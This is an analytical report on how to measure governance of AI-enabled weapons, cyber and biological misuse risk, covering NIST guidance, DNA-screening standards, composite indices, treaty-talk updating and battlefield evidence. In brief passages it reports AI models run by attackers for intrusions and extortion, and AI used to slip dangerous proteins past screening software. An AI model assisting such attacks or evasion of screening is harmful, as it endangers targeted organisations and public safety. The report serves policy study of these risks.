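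NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the most relevant publication for AI developers. It gives them seven objectives: identify possible misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor for misuse afterwards, and publish what they do. Separate appendices apply these objectives to chemical and biological weapons and to cyber attacks. Under the guidance, developers should judge a model's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people could already do without it.

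The guidance has two large gaps. It does not cover targeting software, because the executive order behind it excluded AI used as part of a national security system. It also leaves out small specialised models, such as the drug-discovery model that generated the structure of VX, although it acknowledges that people can misuse them.

NIST released the first draft in July 2024 and revised it after comments from more than 70 experts, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second draft came out on 15 January 2025. Five days later, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it. The comment period still ran until March, but in December 2025 Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still listed the draft as "processing consultation". NIST later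 issued the draft on measuring AI's effect on people's abilities, so the status of the misuse guidelines does not prove that the government lost interest in misuse.

ISO 20688-2 and the industry's protocol both call for companies that make synthetic DNA to check what a customer is ordering and who the customer is. The ISO standard mainly covers production and quality, and leaves companies considerable freedom in how they screen. Under the more specific industry protocol, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who say they account for about 80% of world capacity, compare each ordered gene with a database of regulated pathogens and keep records for eight years.

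The consortium adopted its first protocol in 2009. More than a decade later, nearly every supplier in the MIT test still shipped the disguised influenza fragments. Not every supplier was a member, and the fragments were short enough to fall outside some companies' screening. Even so, it would have been a serious mistake to treat the protocol's existence as proof of effective screening.

The military documents are less developed. An IEEE research group's 2024 report sets out the decisions people should make at each stage of a defence system's life, from before design to after use. NATO's Data and AI Review Board began work in February 2023 on a way to certify that military AI projects follow the alliance's principles of responsible use, and planned to finish that year.

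Most NATO standards are meant to let the allies' equipment work together. One of them, STANAG 4586, helps a control station operate drones from several manufacturers. A count of military drone standards would include it, even though it makes drones more useful without restricting what they may attack.

The first version of China's framework, from 2024, told developers to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training data. The second warned that extremists could obtain such knowledge from AI models. The framework is clearer about weapons than anything in SC 42's catalogue, but it has no penalties and gives outsiders no way to check whether a developer filtered its data.

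### What ISO 14001 did to factories

Nobody has yet measured whether AI standards change what companies do. The best substitute is research on ISO 14001, an environmental management standard first published in 1996. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it requires a company to set goals, assign responsibilities, keep records and correct problems, and an outside auditor can certify that the company does so. Neither standard sets a limit on harm, so a certified factory can legally emit more than an uncertified one.

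In 2005 Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared more than 3,700 American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. After correcting for differences between companies that did and did not seek certification, they found that certified facilities spent less time violating the law.

Other results are less encouraging. In 2007, Philippe Barla reported no significant fall in the solid particles in waste water from 37 Quebec pulp and paper mills after certification. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann reported in 2011 that certified facilities that implemented the standard poorly performed worse than those that had made it part of their daily work. Olivier Boiral and colleagues reviewed 94 studies in 2018 and found that most reported environmental benefits, but many relied on what managers said about their own companies.

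ISO 14001 probably improves conduct a little on average, which is better than the early record of the chemical industry's Responsible Care code. Outside audits may explain part of the difference. A 2013 experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues suggests that who pays the auditor matters a great deal. It covered 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

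Companies generally choose and pay the auditors who certify them under ISO/IEC 42001. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those auditors' competence, but ISO published it only in July 2025. Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses had already announced their certificates in late 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025.

Announcements of certification are the main public data on uptake, and nobody publishes a reliable figure for the share of advanced AI models that certified companies develop. Even a complete count would provide little information about weapons risk, because a developer with weak safeguards against weapons misuse could qualify almost as easily as one with strong safeguards. The likelihood ratio for certification as evidence of strong safeguards is therefore close to 1. Anthropic, for example, received its certificate four months before it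 first applied its stronger biological safeguards, and the certificate did not depend on them.

### Late standards in Europe

In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the law that the standard supports. This presumption applies only after the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, as Intertek Inform's *I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) notes for buyers of the Irish edition of the AI management standard. The European version of that standard, which went out for comment in November 2025 (iTeh, *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*), therefore does not give the presumption merely by being a European standard. JTC 21 has been writing a separate quality management standard for the AI Act.

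The European Commission asked for standards on ten subjects in May 2023, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, with a deadline of 30 April 2025, which the committee missed. In October 2025 the two European organisations behind JTC 21 agreed to let important drafts skip the final vote to try to publish them by the last quarter of 2026, about 18 months late. In November the Commission proposed postponing the duties on many high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because companies would not have the standards in time.

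This delay may have causes other than a loss of interest. Several hundred experts had to agree on rules for systems as different as exam software and medical devices, and a committee can also be late because it is making a text stricter. An analyst can also learn very little about weapons from the delay, because none of the ten subjects is weapons misuse.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which does cover weapons misuse, is a more useful comparison. Independent experts wrote it in about ten months, from September 2024 to July 2025. It was quicker partly because it didn't need a ballot of national standards bodies. An analyst who followed only formal standards would have missed the code.

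AI technology changes faster than either process. In June 2026, more than three years after the release of ChatGPT, SC 42 had not published the amendment that adds generative AI to its main vocabulary standard. Anthropic made four Mythos releases between June and November 2026, a rate that would produce 24 models during a 36-month standards project. Management standards can remain useful despite this pace because they describe procedures that a company can apply to any model, but standards that specify particular tests may be out of date when they are published.

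ISO 20688-2 shows how a standard can avoid falling behind AI between reviews. Its next routine review is due in 2029, about five years after publication, but by 2025 researchers had already used AI to get dangerous proteins past screening software. The software's developers could update their programs without waiting for ISO because the standard does not prescribe the software.

### Who writes the text

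Companies supply much of the expertise. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, examined the 143 members of JTC 21 in January 2025 and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. Under ISO's rules, working group members take part as independent experts instead of national delegates, but their employers usually pay for their time and travel.

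Company experts may weaken a rule that would cost their employer money. But they know which tests are practical, and NIST warns that the specialist knowledge needed to assess chemical and biological misuse is scarce. The makers of gene synthesis equipment and screening software are among the few people who know how a buyer might evade screening. A published standard is therefore better evidence of what the industry will accept than of what would make people safe.

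Rival governments' standards bodies also sit on the same committees. In November 2024 SC 42 had an American chair and secretariat, and a Chinese convener led one of its five main working groups. No single country can block a text. A draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it. If only the 31 participating members of 2020 had voted, that would have taken eight votes, and the United States, China and Russia would have had three between them.

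SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, can agree on far more than the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can. But a government that loses a vote on a standard gives up very little, because it can ignore the result. Its companies may also want a common vocabulary so they can sell products abroad. A standard that both the United States and China supported is therefore weak evidence that either would accept limits on weapons.

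Agreement on terms may not even help with diplomatic arguments about them. SC 42's vocabulary standard defines an "autonomous" system as one that can change its own intended domain of use or its goal without outside intervention, control or oversight. The Zaporizhzhia drone chose its target, but there is no evidence that it could change its goal. It would probably count as automated rather than autonomous under this definition, although it is autonomous under the one that diplomats use in Geneva.

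### Committees that keep meeting

The strongest case for tracking standards work is that technical committees continue to meet when diplomacy stops. In April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, SC 42 held its regular meeting online and approved work on two new subjects, including a study of computing devices for machine learning. Such a committee gives specialists from hostile countries a reason to keep talking, and their governments could draw on its drafts if they later want an agreement.

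Standards can also supply details that laws and treaties leave out. A government that wants all DNA suppliers to screen orders can cite ISO 20688-2 instead of writing its own rules, and a buyer can require compliance in a contract. The law or contract then makes the standard binding, even though the committee that wrote it cannot enforce it. Analysts could measure a standard's influence by recording how many laws and purchasing rules cite it, how much of the market follows it, and how suppliers perform when tested. Tests are the most useful of these for assessing weapons risk because they measure conduct directly.

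Rivals sometimes borrow each other's wording without working through a shared committee. The 2023 American executive order warned of models that lower the barrier for non-experts "to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 2024 framework from China's TC260 described the danger in almost the same words and, like the order, also covered automated discovery of software flaws for cyber attacks. The Chinese drafters had evidently read the American text and found its description of the risk useful. They kept the subject in their second version in September 2025, eight months after Washington revoked the order.

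## Combining the indicators and checking them against events

Mandates, votes, laws, company policies and standards are measured in different units, and in 2026 they did not all move in the same direction. Analysts who want a single measure usually build a composite index, which turns each indicator into a score and averages the scores. They can also estimate how much each observation should change the probability of a specific claim. With either method, they need to check the result against evidence from wars, criminal cases and laboratories.

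### How an index becomes one number

The first step is to put the indicators on a common scale. One method in the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) is min-max scaling:

I = (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is the raw figure, and min and max are the ends of the scale. The choice of ends can affect the score more than the data does. Spain lists 45 governments that endorsed the 2026 REAIM declaration. That count would score 0.23 on a scale from zero to the UN's 193 members, but 0 on a scale from the lowest to the highest total among the three REAIM summits, because 2026 had the lowest.

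The next step is to multiply each score by a weight and add up the results:

Index = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₙIₙ

The weights add up to 1. The OECD handbook describes all weights, including equal ones, as value judgements. With the invented scores below, two reasonable sets of weights give opposite trends.

| Indicator (0–100) | 2025 | 2026 | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty talks | 20 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
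| National laws | 40 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Company safeguards | 70 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Technical standards | 50 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Index with weights A** | **40** | **46** | | |
| **Index with weights B** | **55** | **49** | | |

An analyst worried about autonomous weapons could defend weights A, since governments control armies. An analyst worried about a private group making a pathogen could defend weights B, since an AI company may be the first to notice. Using the same data, the first analyst would report progress and the second would report a decline.

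Averaging also lets a high score make up for a low one. A country with 90 for its laws and 10 for enforcing them averages 50, the same as a country with 50 for each. A geometric mean gives the first country only 30 (the square root of 90 × 10), which better describes its control over misuse.

An indicator's published weight can differ from its real influence on the result. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) compares the official weights in six indices with each component's real influence, which also depends on how the data vary. If every country scored 50 for technical standards, for example, that indicator could not change the ranking even if it had half the total weight.

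Some index builders test how much their choices affect the rankings. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) ranks 135 countries on how responsibly they govern AI. Government policy has a weight of 0.6, the work of civil society 0.1, and background conditions such as the rule of law 0.3. An independent audit recalculated the ranking with other weights and scaling methods. In the published ranges, Norway stayed first, the United States (ranked 27th) moved between 21st and 33rd, and China (ranked 42nd) moved between 40th and 72nd. These ranges leave out each country's best and worst results and all the versions that used geometric means, so the full spread is probably wider.

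*Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) recommends that developers whose rankings are this sensitive consider whether to publish a single index, and show the separate scores beside any index they publish. A stable ranking can still be a poor guide to events, as the Global Health Security Index was for the United States in the COVID-19 pandemic.

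### One summit, three indicators

An index can also count the same event more than once. If a summit ends with a declaration by governments, a pledge by companies and a new standards project, the diplomatic, corporate and standards scores all rise, even though one decision by the host may have led to all three outcomes. The AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 produced two of the three, a government declaration and safety commitments from 16 companies.

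Checking for correlation can help identify duplicate indicators, but it can't settle whether two indicators are duplicates. In the OECD handbook's example, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but they may describe different aspects of how firms adopt technology. To judge whether a standards project duplicates the evidence from a summit, analysts can ask whether the project would have happened without the summit. If a committee had already spent a year preparing the project, it is separate evidence.

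Counting press articles inflates the number of events in the same way. JURIST reported that the November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons fell short of a treaty mandate, and *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) described the same meeting. Software that counted articles would record two setbacks instead of one.

Likelihood ratios do not avoid the problem unless the analyst allows for the link between observations. For two observations the rule is

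LR(E₁ and E₂) = LR(E₁) × LR(E₂ given E₁)

If the declaration, the pledge and the standards project each had a likelihood ratio of 2, multiplying the ratios would give 8 and raise a probability of 5% to about 30%. But if the pledge and the project follow automatically from the declaration, they add no evidence once the declaration is known. The combined ratio is then 2, and the probability rises only to about 10%.

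### What the November mandate implies

Let H be the hypothesis that the United States, Russia and China will all accept a binding limit on autonomous weapons by the end of 2028. All the inputs in this example are assumptions. The starting probability, or prior, is 5%, which equals odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by a likelihood ratio gives the new odds, which convert back into a probability called the posterior.

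The chance of the conference agreeing on at least a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument is assumed to be 0.9 if H is true and 0.6 if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and a posterior of about 7%. A mandate to negotiate a protocol, with assumed chances of 0.6 if H is true and 0.05 if it is false, would have given a ratio of 12 and a posterior of about 39%.

The figure of 7% leaves out something the analyst also knows, which is that the conference considered negotiations and refused them. The same assumptions give a probability for each of the three possible outcomes:

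| Outcome | If H is true | If H is false | Ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate to draft an instrument | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.3% |
| A mandate to elaborate, but not to negotiate | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 2.8% |
| A mandate to negotiate a protocol | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 39% |

The actual outcome therefore lowers the probability from 5% to about 3%. An index based only on the step reached would have shown an improvement.

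The prior makes a large difference:

| Prior | At least a mandate to elaborate | Elaborate, but not negotiate | Negotiate a protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 1% | 20% |
| 5% | 7% | 3% | 39% |
| 20% | 27% | 12% | 75% |

The other inputs are also debatable. A government can join negotiations and reject the result, so the probability of a negotiating mandate when H is false may be higher than 0.05. Raising it to 0.15 cuts the posterior probability of H given a mandate from 39% to 17%, but raises the posterior given the actual outcome only from 2.8% to 3.4%.

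The assumption of 0.6 matters more for the actual outcome. Moscow and Washington could change their minds in 2027, so a refusal in 2026 may be only weak evidence about 2028. If only 30% of the futures in which H is true began with a mandate to negotiate, the ratio for the actual outcome would be 0.60 / 0.55, or about 1.1. On these inputs, the mandate is at most mildly bad news.

Forecasters could supply better inputs than one analyst's guesses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a project with the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which professional forecasters estimate how likely confidence-building measures on AI and nuclear weapons are to succeed.

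### Evidence from the battlefield

Autonomous attacks probably happened before the July 2026 drone attack that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but did not say whether the drones had killed anyone. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone could find and attack 64 kinds of Russian military equipment by itself, and had done so on a small scale. Saker was selling the drone, and outsiders could not check its claims.

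The wreckage from Zaporizhzhia is much better evidence, so part of the apparent increase since 2023 may come from better documentation. No public record lists every attack and who or what chose its target, so nobody can calculate what share of drone strikes is autonomous.

Spending and purchasing data suggest that military AI is spreading. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* cites an estimate that world military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes Georgetown University research on thousands of purchase requests that the Chinese military has issued since 2022. The researchers found prototypes of AI for piloting combat vehicles and for identifying and striking targets. A purchase request shows what a military wants to buy, which a diplomatic speech does not, but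 the system may never work.

AI-assisted targeting is already routine in some wars. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system used in Gaza. The officers said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that people sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a target, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, up to about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence. The Belfer Center report describes Lavender as a tool for "high-precision targeting". A rule requiring human approval of each strike would have allowed the 20-second checks.

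In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, the US military used Maven on a much larger scale. Newsweek reported in November that the system had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Hiebert, citing the Wall Street Journal and Axios, reports that American forces relied on Claude, through Maven, hours after the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic. An analyst who tracked only announcements would have recorded the end of Claude's military use the day before the military used it to help plan the war.

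What went wrong at the school in Minab remains disputed. Maven may have recommended the site even if, as Petraeus believes, a person made the final decision. Press accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had still not published its findings on 26 November. These explanations call for different remedies. An old database needs correcting whether or not software reads it, whereas too much reliance on AI calls for slower and better-informed human checks. Until the findings are public, Minab is good evidence that the US military used AI in targeting on a large scale, but not that AI caused this mistake.

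### Cyber attacks and a laboratory trial

The best-documented AI-run cyber attacks are the two that Anthropic reported in 2025. The data theft and extortion it described in August affected at least 17 organisations. The Chinese state-backed group it described in November broke into only a few of its roughly 30 targets. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the group still had to check its results.

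A count of such cases can include attacks that never happened. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their laboratory prototype, so anyone who had listed it as a criminal attack would have had to remove it.

For biology, researchers can run an experiment instead of waiting for an attack. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.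 The main test was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the one for cell culture came close. Participants with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

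The result is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but less so than the headline suggests. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and companies have since replaced the models several times.

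Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the trial's results, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median of 40%. After learning the results, respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. That is a likelihood ratio of about 0.67, which means they treated the trial as limited evidence about the danger.

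### Two trends and no proof of a cause

Diplomatic activity increased between 2023 and 2026. States moved closer to drafting rules on autonomous weapons, and according to Bruun and colleagues the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026. There is much less evidence of coordination. REAIM endorsements fell, the United States began voting against UN resolutions it had previously supported, and no government appears to have given up an autonomous weapon or a targeting system because others did. Use of these weapons and targeting systems spread over the same years.

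Four years in which both talks and use increased cannot show whether talks work. Use may have spread even faster without them, and the trends alone cannot separate the effect of diplomacy from that of falling hardware prices or the war in Ukraine, where jamming gives an advantage to drones that need no operator.

Greater military use of AI can also lead to more meetings between governments. Bruun and colleagues report that the use of AI in Gaza and Ukraine led policymakers to pay particular attention to software that helps commanders choose targets. But the growth in talks does not show that governments are losing control, since they might have met anyway to prepare for weapons they expected.

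A better test would compare governments that accepted a commitment with similar ones that did not, both before and after it was made. If governments that endorsed a REAIM declaration tightened their rules on targeting software more than others did, the declaration might have contributed. The comparison would have to account for the fact that governments choose whether to endorse, as research on treaties does. Documents showing that a ministry changed a particular system because of the commitment would be stronger evidence.

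### Forecasts of what policies would achieve

Since nobody can run history twice, some researchers ask experts how much a policy would lower the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, whether by accident or on purpose. The specialists' median answers were as follows:

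| Scenario | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumptions about AI | 0.3% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The two policies together would remove about 90% of the added risk. That is a strong reason to track both, but analysts should not assume the reduction has happened yet. In the survey, the safeguards included keeping the leading models' weights private, and major economies required screening by law. Neither condition fully holds in December 2026, since open-weight models remain available and the American screening rules don't cover privately funded buyers.

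The specialists surveyed also underestimated how soon AI would match a top team of virologists on a written test about laboratory problems, and perhaps overestimated how much this would matter. Most thought it would not happen until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. The specialists expected the annual risk to reach 1.5% if AI did this well on the test. However, participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues could use o3, and it did not measurably help them finish the core tasks.

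*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result with a separate model. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker could rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The model assumes that AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the model reached similar median figures. The estimate is therefore not just one person's unusual view, but there is no series of past attacks to test it against.

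Nuclear forecasts are more directly relevant to diplomatic indicators. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 forecasters with strong track records. The median expert saw a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045, and the median forecaster saw a 1% chance. The median expert estimated that six policies together would halve the risk. The experts expected the most effective policy, a secure crisis communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, to cut the risk by 25%, but gave it only a 15% chance of adoption. Its expected reduction in risk was therefore 0.15 × 25%, or about 4%.

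Summits between rivals did not change the median forecast. This supports giving more weight to a working communications line than to the meeting that announced it. However, the survey was about nuclear catastrophe, so its figures do not apply to the US-Chinese channel for AI incidents. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes such exercises as useful mainly for revealing where experts disagree, for example over how far a war would escalate after the first nuclear weapon was used. Forecasts used this way show which missing facts are most worth collecting.

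### Pairing each indicator with a direct measure

Most of the direct measures below are only partly public, and some would require governments or companies to release totals they now keep secret.

| Indicator | Best use | Commonest error | Direct measure to pair with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty mandates and drafts | Finding what the most reluctant governments will accept | Treating a new mandate as a sign that binding limits are close | Examined wreckage and a record of attacks showing how the weapon chose its target |
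| UN votes and summit endorsements | Spotting a change in one government's position | Comparing totals for different texts or dates | That government's weapons purchases and rules on use |
| Statements by the United States and China | Learning which subjects both will discuss | Relying on one side's account | Tests and real uses of the incident channel |
| Counts of AI laws | Measuring political attention | Treating the count as capacity to enforce | Prosecutions, inspections and penalties |
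| Scores for national capacity | Finding missing institutions | Expecting the score to predict performance in a crisis | Exercises and test orders to DNA suppliers |
| Company safety frameworks | Holding a company to its own rules | Leaving out companies that publish nothing | Outside attempts to defeat safeguards, and trials with novices |
| Company limits on military use | Seeing what a company will refuse under pressure | Assuming that the customer cannot buy elsewhere | Contract terms and yearly totals of use by purpose |
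| Technical standards | Tracking agreed terms and procedures | Treating a certificate as proof of safety | The share of companies that pass realistic tests |
| Composite index | Deciding which separate scores to examine | Counting one event several times | The direct measures for its most heavily weighted parts |
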